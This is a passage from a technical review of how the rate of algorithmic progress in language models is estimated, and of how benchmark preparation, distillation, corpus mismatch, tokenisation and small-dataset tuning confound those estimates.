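Scher (2025) used the simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a score falls once some model has reached it. This "catch-up" progress differs from progress at the frontier, which is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models. Catch-up may well be faster, because later developers know the score is achievable and can train their models on the output of earlier ones.

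Scher combined compute estimates from Epoch AI's database with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from March 2023 to September 2025. For thresholds at every five points from 5 to 65, Scher picked each model that reached the threshold with less compute than any before it, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope is a 16× reduction per year. The average is 57× when weighted by Scher's judgement. Scher's overall guess, which also takes other studies into account, is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

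Each of these lines passes through only two to eight models, and the slopes range from 2× per year at 50 points to about 30,000× at 45 points. The median is a better summary than the weighted average because removing the 45-point threshold leaves the median at 16× but lowers the weighted average from 57× to about 25×.

The 45-point line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with far less compute, according to an uncertain estimate by Epoch AI. As Scher acknowledges, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. One commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely considered inefficient, were responsible for the results. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×. The commenter conceded this but still thought that such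 a wide spread of slopes made the method unreliable.

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 240 million times (5^12) per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this pair as an example of how direct comparisons can mislead. The companies most likely differed in how efficiently they used compute, and treating that difference as one month of progress makes progress look extremely fast. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the slope at 50 points rose from 2× per year to 2.65 × 10^16× per year.

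A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released about 7.5 months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of about 40 per year. But the newer model was tested with reasoning switched on, so it generated many more tokens before answering and was more expensive to run than the larger model. Scher's analysis always uses a model's score at its highest reasoning effort and doesn't count this extra computation. Some of the measured saving in training compute therefore comes from using more compute to answer questions. This doesn't explain the whole saving, because the two base models also had very similar scores before post-training.

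### Estimates from 2026

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, regressed scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, on training compute, release period and developer. Including the developer allowed some to be more efficient than others, which partly answers Whitfill's objection that the 2024 regression treated all developers as equally good. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, far more than the 2024 regression, and left out reasoning models because the compute these use when answering was unknown.

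They found that progress shared by all developers between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025) was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain averages roughly 3.5× per year. However, the coefficients imply a gain of 7.8× by the middle period and no further progress after that.

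The result also depends heavily on the sample. For the 122 models from major developers, the same formula gives a total gain of 2.2×, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress. For the half of those models with the most compute, it gives 51×. In this smaller sample, the estimated rise in scores over time is 2.6 times as large on the regression's log-odds scale. The estimated effect of extra compute is also only about half as large as in the full sample, so a given rise in scores is equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

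Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same developer. After accounting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. This gap is larger than a year of progress under nearly all the estimates above, which explains why lines fitted to a few models have such erratic slopes.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. The study used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with errors below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. If algorithms improved several-fold every year on all tasks, the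 limits should have risen on all six benchmarks. This suggests that recent gains are concentrated in certain skills, and that any average rate of progress depends strongly on the choice of benchmarks.

The price of using models gives a related estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 3.22× per year (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×). The estimate covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. But it measures the cost of running a model, which can fall even if training becomes no more efficient. None of the newer estimates has become standard, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for its figure of roughly 2× to 6× per year.

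### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress reviews most of these estimates and gives a best guess of around 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. To check whether such a rate is plausible, it compares DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. At 10× per year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more compute-efficient.

A millionfold gain is hard to explain by algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, and it has newer forms of attention and of encoding word order, but the two models otherwise have much in common. Lower rates are easier to believe. Over six years, a rate of 3× per year gives a gain of about 730×, and 6× per year gives about 47,000×.

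The check makes it unlikely that new algorithms produced gains at a rate of 10× throughout the period. The recent rate could still be that high, because progress may have sped up with the growth of post-training. Epoch AI suggests that better data accounts for much of the total, and that some changes in method became more valuable as developers used more compute.

A direct comparison over a similar period gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this improvement is equivalent to algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× per year.

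### Training on the test task

Benchmark scores can also rise because developers prepare their models for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, or choosing the mix of text by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't regard it as cheating. It differs from training on the test data, in which a model sees the actual questions and answers and may memorise them.

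They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those from before November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, with those from after. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. These gains would count as algorithmic progress in any of the calculations above.

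Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. This fine-tuning took very little compute compared with pretraining. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a percentage point on both tests, too small to be statistically significant.

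Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether the scores were equal because the fine-tuning settings happened to suit older models, and found no such effect. They also ran a test using only older models, in which they fine-tuned copies of those with at least 7 × 10^21 FLOP of pretraining compute. At equal compute, the copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the older models that had not been fine-tuned, an advantage similar to that of the newer models. This difference also disappeared when both groups received the same further fine-tuning.

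Another experiment makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the standard test measures which answer a model assigns the highest probability to as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on this test. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, with all the options listed, newer models did much better. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had more likely become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

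These experiments don't imply that algorithms stopped improving. They cover base models up to 2024 and a limited set of skills, and practice on a task can be useful outside the benchmark too. But an older model could gain most of the same advantage from fine-tuning that takes little compute. The compute-equivalent gain measures how much more pretraining the older model would need to match the newer one, which can be enormous if its only weakness is the question format.

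*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for a related problem by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers publish scores with ones on which they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with the paper's k of 0.168 it is equivalent to doubling training compute, so it may not be negligible. The comparison would also miss preparation that helps on both groups, such as general practice with multiple-choice questions.

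### Distillation and synthetic data

Synthetic data (training text that another model wrote) raises the same accounting problem as distillation. Most studies count only the small model's training compute, not the compute used to train the teacher and generate its output.

Suppose an older model took 10^24 FLOP to reach some score. A developer trains a teacher with 10^25 FLOP and uses it to train a small model that reaches the same score with 10^23 FLOP. The usual calculation shows a tenfold gain. Including the teacher's compute brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten times what the older model needed.

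Whether an estimate should include distilled models depends on the question it is meant to answer. Scher argues for including them in estimates of catch-up progress, because in practice developers will use existing models to train new ones and won't need to train the teacher themselves. This is reasonable for predicting how soon others can match a known capability, but it is a poor guide to how far better methods could push the frontier with a fixed amount of compute. As Epoch AI points out, distilling a model trained with 10^25 FLOP lets developers reproduce its abilities with less compute, but doesn't show how to get greater abilities from 10^25 FLOP.

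But distillation may not explain most of the measured progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them from its main estimate of 6× per year, and including them lowers the estimate only to about 5×.

But the exclusion is incomplete, because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation or how much synthetic data they used. The Rosetta Stone paper suggests that even OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models of its time, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Some models in the "non-distilled" sample may therefore have been distilled too, which could be one reason the two estimates are so close.

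## How changes in training and test text distort the record

Newer models score higher on benchmarks partly because developers prepare them for the question format. In the perplexity record, though, older models were often better prepared for the test. Early researchers usually trained a language model on the training split of the benchmark they tested it on, so a model tested on WikiText-103 was trained only on Wikipedia articles. Later developers trained on huge collections of web pages and then tested on WikiText-103 or Penn Treebank, often with no further training on the benchmark.

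The benchmarks' own training splits are small. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) reports about 900,000 words for Penn Treebank, 2 million for WikiText-2 and 100 million for WikiText-103. Training on so little text causes separate problems, but the change in the kind of text would matter even if the amount had stayed the same.

### Why the lowest possible loss depends on the training text

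Let P be the true probabilities of the next token in the test text, and Q the probabilities that the model assigns. The expected loss on the test text is the sum of two parts:

test loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the test text, which is the loss of a model whose Q equals P. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/Q) over the test text. It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise, so it measures the mismatch between the model and the text.

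If the training and test text come from the same source, H(P) is the irreducible loss E in the scaling law, and the mismatch consists of the penalties for limited parameters and limited data, which both shrink with scale. If the sources differ, a bigger model with more training text gets closer to the probabilities of its training text, so some mismatch with the test text remains at any scale.

Suppose that after a certain phrase Wikipedia continues with "metres" half the time and "feet" the other half, while web pages continue with "feet" nine times out of ten. A perfect model of Wikipedia has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that word. A perfect model of the web pages has an average loss on Wikipedia of −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1, or 1.20 nats, and more compute can't remove the extra 0.51 nats.

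Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) estimated such limits for real text in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, one of which was entirely code, and tested the models on the other datasets too. They then fitted a scaling law to each set of test losses. The law's constant term estimates the loss that a model of unlimited size would reach on one dataset after training on unlimited text from another. This loss was often well above the limit for models trained on the test dataset itself, even for two similar mixtures, SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus. These limits are extrapolations, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that errors in them explain many of their failed predictions.

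In theory, even a small share of training text from the same source as the test text can almost remove the effect of a mismatch between the two. If a fraction w of the training documents comes from the test source, an ideal model gives every test document at least w times its true probability. This adds at most ln(1/w) nats to the loss on the whole document. For w = 1%, that is 4.6 nats, or about 0.005 nats per token in a Wikipedia article of 1,000 tokens. The first few sentences identify the text as a Wikipedia article, and the later predictions can then be as good as those of a model trained only on Wikipedia. Real models fall short of this ideal, but whether a web corpus includes Wikipedia can still matter far more than Wikipedia's share of the corpus would suggest.

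The regression that gave the eight-month estimate has no term for any of this. It includes the size of the training dataset but treats 100 million words of Wikipedia and 100 million words of web pages as equivalent. It has a separate constant for each benchmark, but these constants account only for differences in the test text. If training corpora came to resemble the benchmarks more closely over the years, the regression would count the resulting fall in loss as algorithmic progress. It would underestimate algorithmic progress if the resemblance weakened.

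### Two known results and two missing ones

Suppose an LSTM trained on Wikipedia has a loss of 3.5 nats on a Wikipedia test, and a later transformer trained on web text with the same compute has a loss of 3.0. Nobody has trained the LSTM on web text or the transformer on Wikipedia. The table shows three possibilities for the missing results. All numbers are invented.

| | LSTM, Wikipedia (known) | Transformer, web text (known) | LSTM, web text (missing) | Transformer, Wikipedia (missing) |
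|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Case B | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Case C | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

In case A, the transformer is only 0.1 nats better than the LSTM on either training text, and the change of text accounts for the other 0.4. In case B, the transformer is 0.8 nats better, but training on web text raises the loss by 0.3, which offsets part of the gain. In case C, the transformer is no better on Wikipedia but 0.4 nats better on web text, so the benefit of the architecture depends on the training text.

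In the published regression, doubling compute lowers the loss by about 1.5%. At that rate, the transformer's advantage on web text is equivalent to a four- or fivefold increase in compute in case A and a roughly 50,000-fold increase in case B.

In a regression on hundreds of models, the direction of the bias depends on whether the text changed with the date or with the size of the dataset. Suppose the mismatch between training and test text raises the loss of every web-trained model by 5%. If developers switched to web text at a certain date, regardless of dataset size, later models have higher losses than their methods alone would produce, and the regression underestimates progress.

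But web corpora are also much larger than the benchmarks' training splits. If the mismatch grows with dataset size instead, extra data appears to help less than it does. Over a hundredfold increase in data, a true exponent β of 0.051 would be estimated as the published 0.040. Since the rate of progress in using data is β_year/β, the regression would overestimate that rate, giving a doubling time for data efficiency of 0.77 years when the true value was about 1 year.

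One early study shows how much the training text can affect a comparison of architectures. In *Language Models with Transformers*, Wang, Li and Smola (2019) adapted GPT, a transformer that OpenAI had trained on books, to WikiText-103. When they updated only its output layer, its perplexity was 63.5, worse than the 51.9 of an LSTM trained on WikiText-103 with the same tokens. When they also updated some of GPT's internal layers, its perplexity fell to 35.5. The ranking also reversed on Penn Treebank, where GPT's perplexity fell from 68.8 to 41.9 and the LSTM's was 44.9.

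Wang and colleagues blamed GPT's poor initial scores on the transformer's weak handling of word order, and they added LSTM layers to fix it. However, the version with a perplexity of 35.5 had no LSTM layers. The version that added LSTM layers and left GPT's internal layers unchanged had a perplexity of 36.6. Both versions had many more parameters that could be trained on Wikipedia, so a mismatch between books and Wikipedia explains the initial scores better than a weakness of the architecture does.

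### The audit of the perplexity data

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues list the inconsistencies in their data and conclude that these don't substantially undermine their results. For the effect of training text, they rely on an experiment in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a corpus of the same name. The corpus has 22 sources, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. Gao and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on 40-gigabyte samples of three corpora, after removing passages that overlapped with the test text. Perplexity on WikiText was 5.59 for the model trained on the Pile, 8.27 for CC-100 (a filtered collection of web pages) and 11.75 for unfiltered web pages.

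Ho and colleagues describe the fall from 8.27 to 5.59 as the effect of including Wikipedia and other high-quality data. The Pile does include such data, but the experiment compares whole corpora, and Wikipedia makes up only 1.5% of the Pile by weight. CC-100's creators also filtered it with a language model trained on Wikipedia, which Gao and colleagues think removed pages that were too similar to Wikipedia as well as those that were too different. Nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from Wikipedia itself.

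The fall in perplexity is ln(8.27/5.59), or 0.39 nats. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, or 0.105 nats, so the change of corpus is equivalent to 3.7 years of progress. The change from unfiltered web pages to the Pile is equivalent to seven years.

However, Gao and colleagues report perplexity per GPT-2 token, while most older WikiText scores are per word, and some words consist of several tokens. If words averaged 1.2 tokens, for example, the two measures would differ by 0.47 nats per word, or about 4.5 years of progress.

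Comparing the losses proportionally avoids this problem, because converting from tokens to words multiplies both by the same factor. The loss is 18.5% lower with the Pile in either unit. In Ho and colleagues' preferred formula, the two penalties shrink by 0.4% and 3.6% per year, so the total loss can't fall faster than 3.6% per year. At that rate, an 18.5% fall takes 5.7 years. Correcting for units therefore makes the effect of the corpus look larger.

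Ho and colleagues still expect a minor effect on their estimate, partly because they think most models in their data were trained on large general corpora, but their own counts make this doubtful. More than half of the models aren't transformers, and most of these are recurrent networks, which researchers often trained on the benchmark alone. They also report a typical vocabulary of about 268,000 entries for WikiText-103, which is the benchmark's own word list, whereas GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Even if models trained on the benchmark were a minority, they could strongly affect the trend because they are concentrated in the early years.

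They argue more convincingly that the problem should affect only a few models, such as GPT-2, that came out after the switch to web text but before developers commonly included Wikipedia. Early models trained on Wikipedia itself, and many later ones had it in their training data, so the mismatch would be largest in the middle of the period and might have little effect on the overall trend. It would have more effect on direct comparisons with GPT-2, which later models could match with less compute partly because they had trained on Wikipedia.

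### Tokenisation

Changing how text is split into tokens can lower perplexity even if the model's predictions are no better. Ho and colleagues cite a reduction of about 30% when Wang and colleagues switched an LSTM from whole words to pieces of words. *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) lists a perplexity of 54.4 on Penn Treebank for the word-level version. Wang and colleagues got 38.0 (30% lower) with the vocabulary of BERT and 44.9 (17% lower) with that of GPT, both early transformers.

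Wang and colleagues don't mention converting their results back to words. The conversion is

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens per word)

Suppose the new vocabulary splits the text into 1.1 tokens per word. A model with a perplexity of 54.4 per word then has a perplexity of 37.8 per token, even though it gives the whole text the same probability. The change of unit alone could explain the entire 30%.

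The same problem affects a comparison that otherwise looks fair. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports test perplexities of 41.8 for an LSTM and 40.6 for a 12-layer transformer, both trained on WikiText-103. The LSTM predicted whole words from a vocabulary of 267,735, while the transformer predicted word pieces from a vocabulary of 28,439. If the transformer's perplexity is per piece, the LSTM was better per word as long as the text had more than 1.008 pieces per word, which it almost certainly did because the transformer's vocabulary was only about a tenth as large.

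Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the switch to word pieces may exaggerate progress from GPT onwards. To test this, they added a term for vocabulary size to their formula. The resulting doubling time was 8.0 months, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 17.1, and the formula predicted held-out models no better than before. But as they point out, vocabularies vary little within each benchmark, so the data contain little information about the effect of changing them. This similarity between vocabularies is still somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that relatively few scores are in different units. However, those few probably come from recent, large models, which strongly influence the estimated trend.

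### Text clean-up, stride and context length

WikiText-103 contains artefacts from the way its creators split the text into words. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-2's developers undid these artefacts, which lowered the model's perplexity by about 10%. Runtime adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting to the text it is being tested on, sometimes has a similarly large effect.

Other changes made newer models look worse. Evaluators usually move a fixed-length window along the test text. A short stride, or step between windows, gives most tokens plenty of preceding text but takes more compute. Evaluators of large models often saved compute by using a longer stride, which can raise perplexity by around 10%.

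| Change | Effect on perplexity | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| CC-100 to the Pile | 8.27 to 5.59 | −0.39 |
| Words to word pieces | about −30% | −0.36 |
| Undoing artefacts in WikiText-103 | about −10% | −0.11 |
| Longer stride | about +10% | +0.10 |

Ho and colleagues argue that a 10% fall in perplexity every year is too large for changes in evaluation procedures to explain. Comparing yearly rates is misleading, because a switch to word pieces happens only once but affects every later model that uses them. A better comparison is between the one-off changes and the total progress over the period. Eleven years of 10% falls add up to 1.16 nats, while the changes in the table add up to a fall of 0.76.

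The true effect on the trend is probably much smaller than this. Few models combine all four changes, the figures come from different models and units, and early models benefited from training on the benchmark. Even so, the sizes are too similar to assume that the net effect is small.

Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, may matter as much. It grew over the years, and a model with more context can usually predict the next token better. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate, from published relationships between context and loss, that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. They didn't control for context length. If their measured progress includes the whole effect, removing it would lengthen their doubling time from 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months.

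Whether to remove the gain from longer context depends on the question. Some of it is algorithmic progress, because methods such as FlashAttention greatly reduced the time and memory needed to process long contexts. But an evaluator can also lower an unchanged model's loss by giving it more context during the test, which involves no improvement in training methods.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

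To compare two architectures, researchers must train both on the same corpus, with the same tokeniser and context length, and test them on the same text in the same way. If the tokenisers must differ, bits per byte is a better measure than perplexity. Bits per byte is the total loss on the test text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes, so splitting the text into more tokens doesn't automatically lower it. Gao and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

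Kaplan and colleagues met several of these conditions in their 2020 comparison of LSTMs and transformers, which used the same training data and context length for both. The LSTMs fell behind only on later tokens, so a test on short passages could have shown a tie. A fair comparison should therefore state the context length for which it holds. Kaplan and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters, excluding embeddings, so their result doesn't directly give a compute-equivalent gain.

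Tuning effort is hard to equalise across architectures. Identical settings aren't enough, because a learning rate that suits a transformer may be poor for an LSTM. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) noted that earlier scaling studies had each used only one transformer implementation, and argued for comparing many architectures on the same software and hardware. Sharing these removes some accidental differences, but researchers still have to search for good settings for each architecture.

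A comparison with an older method should also use a strong version of that method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) bases its LSTM on one of the best recipes from before the transformer. The researchers used a single layer and also trained two-layer LSTMs as a check, which did worse at every scale. This makes it less likely that the transformer's advantage comes from a poorly configured LSTM, though the check covers only one of many settings.

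### How far the training data determine transfer

A fair comparison on one corpus may still give a different result from a comparison on another, as in case C. Research on loss-to-loss scaling bears on this question. It studies how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that as models grew, their losses on other texts fell in parallel with the loss on web text like their training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues extended this to more varied corpora and proposed the formula

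L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

L₀ is the model's loss on its training distribution, E₀ is the irreducible loss there, and L₁ is the model's loss on the other text. E₁|₀ is the lowest L₁ that training on the first distribution can reach. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the drop in L₁ is proportional to the drop in L₀. For models trained on FineWeb, a corpus of web pages, and tested on code, κ was above 1, so equal reductions in loss on web text reduced loss on code by less and less.

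Brandfonbrener and colleagues used only one architecture. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed over 6,000 model checkpoints to find out what changes the relationship. They varied the corpus, architecture, tokeniser, model size, context length and optimiser settings. Changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or tokeniser usually had little effect, and the other factors had almost none.

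Their data provide a modern version of the missing results. The table shows test losses for a transformer (Llama) and a state-space model (Mamba), each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. The version of the Pile used here excludes copyrighted text, and FineWeb-Edu and C4 are corpora of web pages.

| Training corpus | Llama, Pile test | Mamba, Pile test | Llama, FineWeb-Edu test | Mamba, FineWeb-Edu test |
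|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.89 | 4.02 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| C4 | 4.05 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 3.31 |

On the Pile test, switching the training corpus changes the loss by more than 1 nat, while switching the architecture changes it by at most 0.13. If the published record contained only Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu and Llama trained on the Pile, Llama would appear to be 1.27 nats better, nearly all of it because of the corpus. If it contained only Mamba trained on the Pile and Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba would appear to be 1.14 nats better.

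These results concern how a loss on one text translates into a loss on another. A better architecture can still reach a given training loss with much less compute, and the results suggest that such gains carry over between tests. Suppose an older architecture needs four times as much compute to match a newer one's loss on a shared training corpus. If both follow the same loss-to-loss curve, they will also match on any other test text, so the gain is fourfold there too. This doesn't hold if the two architectures were trained on different corpora.

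It is less clear whether a gain measured after training on one corpus also holds after training on another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared models of equal size trained on equal amounts of text from different corpora. Increasing scale reduced loss much more for some corpora than for others, but they didn't test whether this differs between architectures. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' data, Llama's average loss on general text was equal to or slightly lower than Mamba's for all three training corpora and both model sizes. On question-answering tasks, though, which architecture did better depended on the corpus and the model size.

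Mayilvahanan and colleagues think other architectures are unlikely to behave very differently, but they tested no LSTMs. Mamba is a useful substitute because it also carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. But it is a much newer design, and LSTMs are weak on later tokens, so their results could depend more on the length of the test documents.

Llama and Mamba also don't match perfectly. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, both have a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, but Llama's loss is 3.2% lower on the Pile, and Mamba's is 8% lower on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Both differences also appear in the slightly smaller models, so they may not be random. They are small compared with the effect of the corpus, but Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage over older architectures at only 4.6% of the loss. The choice of test text alone could noticeably change an advantage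 of that size.

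## Why results from small datasets measure something different

Even if every model had trained and tested on the same kind of text, the amount of text would still affect which methods look best. Many early perplexity results come from corpora that are tiny by modern standards. For comparison, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) took its training text from olmo-mix-1124, a corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens.

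| Corpus | Training text | Size relative to Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million words | 1 |
| WikiText-2 | 2 million words | 2 |
| WikiText-103 | 100 million words | 110 |
| olmo-mix-1124 | 3.9 trillion tokens | about 4 million |

### Many passes over little text

A language model learns very little from a single pass through a million words, so early researchers trained for many epochs. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, for example, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) lowered the learning rate only after 3,000 training steps without improvement, which is about seven passes through Penn Treebank. Their larger models had 24 million parameters, or about 27 for every word of training text, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter.

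A model with that many parameters can memorise its training text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, while its loss on new text stops falling and then rises. This overfitting was the main obstacle on small corpora, and the methods that helped most were regularisers, which make memorising harder. Dropout sets a random share p of the network's internal values to zero at each training step and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps their average the same. Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is all the parameters and λ sets the strength, so training favours small parameter values.

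Gains from regularisation can vanish when a model sees each token about once. Every token is new when the model predicts it, so the training loss already measures performance on unseen text, and there is little overfitting to prevent. Dropout still adds noise and switches off part of the network, which may make the model slightly worse. A regulariser could therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain on Penn Treebank and none in a single pass over a web corpus.

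The opposite error is also possible. An architecture that can learn more complicated patterns may overfit sooner, and so perform worse than a simpler one on a small corpus but better with more text.

### Tuned LSTMs against newer architectures

By 2017, several new recurrent architectures had better published results on Penn Treebank than the LSTM. Melis and colleagues suspected that uneven tuning explained the difference. They compared the LSTM with the recurrent highway network, which applies several processing steps to each word, and with NAS, a design that an automated search had selected for its performance on Penn Treebank.

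On the two word-level corpora, Melis and colleagues gave every architecture the same number of parameters, either 10 or 24 million. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the weight decay, the dropout rates and the share of parameters used for embeddings. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table shows test perplexities for models with about 24 million parameters. The tuned LSTM has the lowest perplexity of the three architectures on each corpus, but it was tried with one, two and four layers, while the other two were tried at only one depth each.

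| Architecture | Penn Treebank, earlier paper | Penn Treebank, tuned | WikiText-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. Even a tuned LSTM with 10 million parameters had a perplexity of 59.6, better than the 62.4 published for a NAS model with 54 million. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different random seeds and concluded that a difference of 1 point was reliable. Merity and colleagues, working independently at the same time, reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank with a well-regularised LSTM.

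Regularisation mattered more than the choice of architecture. When Melis and colleagues removed variational dropout, which drops the same values at every time step of a sequence, the LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5 and the recurrent highway network's from 62.2 to 71.7. With dropout, the two tuned architectures differed by only 3.9 points.

Good settings didn't transfer well even between two small corpora. An LSTM tuned for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2, compared with 65.9 when tuned for WikiText-2 itself. With 24 million parameters, four layers did better than one on Penn Treebank (58.3 against 59.5) but worse on WikiText-2 (67.6 against 65.9).

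The third corpus, Enwik8, has 90 million characters of training text, and Melis and colleagues considered regularisation least important there. With 46 million parameters, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network both scored 1.30 bits per character, and NAS scored 1.33. None beat the earlier record of 1.27, set by a recurrent highway network. Melis and colleagues attributed the gap to their limit of 14 epochs, about a tenth of the number the record-setting network was trained for.

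Much of the progress that researchers credited to new architectures at the time therefore probably came from tuning and regularisation. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the inventors of the recurrent highway network had already tuned it thoroughly, which left less room for improvement.

The LSTM results also show how such gains enter estimates of algorithmic progress. The perplexity of 78.4 comes from Zaremba and colleagues' 2014 LSTM, which had the same number of parameters and training text as the tuned LSTM. Perplexity fell by 26% in three years, almost exactly in line with Ho and colleagues' trend of 10% per year. If doubling compute lowers the loss by 1.5%, as in their regression with a transformer term, this improvement is equivalent to using about 25 times as much compute.

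Some of this gain would carry over to larger corpora, such as the part that came from saving parameters by using the same embeddings for input and output. But the part that came from preventing overfitting is weak evidence of gains for a model trained on a single pass through trillions of tokens. The 25-fold figure also excludes the tuner's hundreds of failed trials.

### What a repeated token is worth

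The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues assumes that every training token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended it to repeated text by training more than 400 transformers, some for up to 1,500 epochs. They replaced the numbers of parameters and tokens with effective numbers, N′ and D′:

L = E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β

D′ = U_D + U_D × R_D* × (1 − e^(−R_D/R_D*))

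U_D is the number of distinct tokens, and R_D is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one). R_D* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15. The other letters have the same meanings as in the original law.

The formula for parameters has the same form:

N′ = U_N + U_N × R_N* × (1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*))

U_N is the smaller of the model's parameter count N and the compute-optimal parameter count for U_D tokens. R_N = N/U_N − 1 measures how far N exceeds that optimum, and R_N* sets how quickly the extra parameters lose value.

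Suppose a model passes over a corpus of one million tokens 40 times. Then U_D is 1 million, R_D is 39, and

D′ = 1 million × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15))) ≈ 14.9 million

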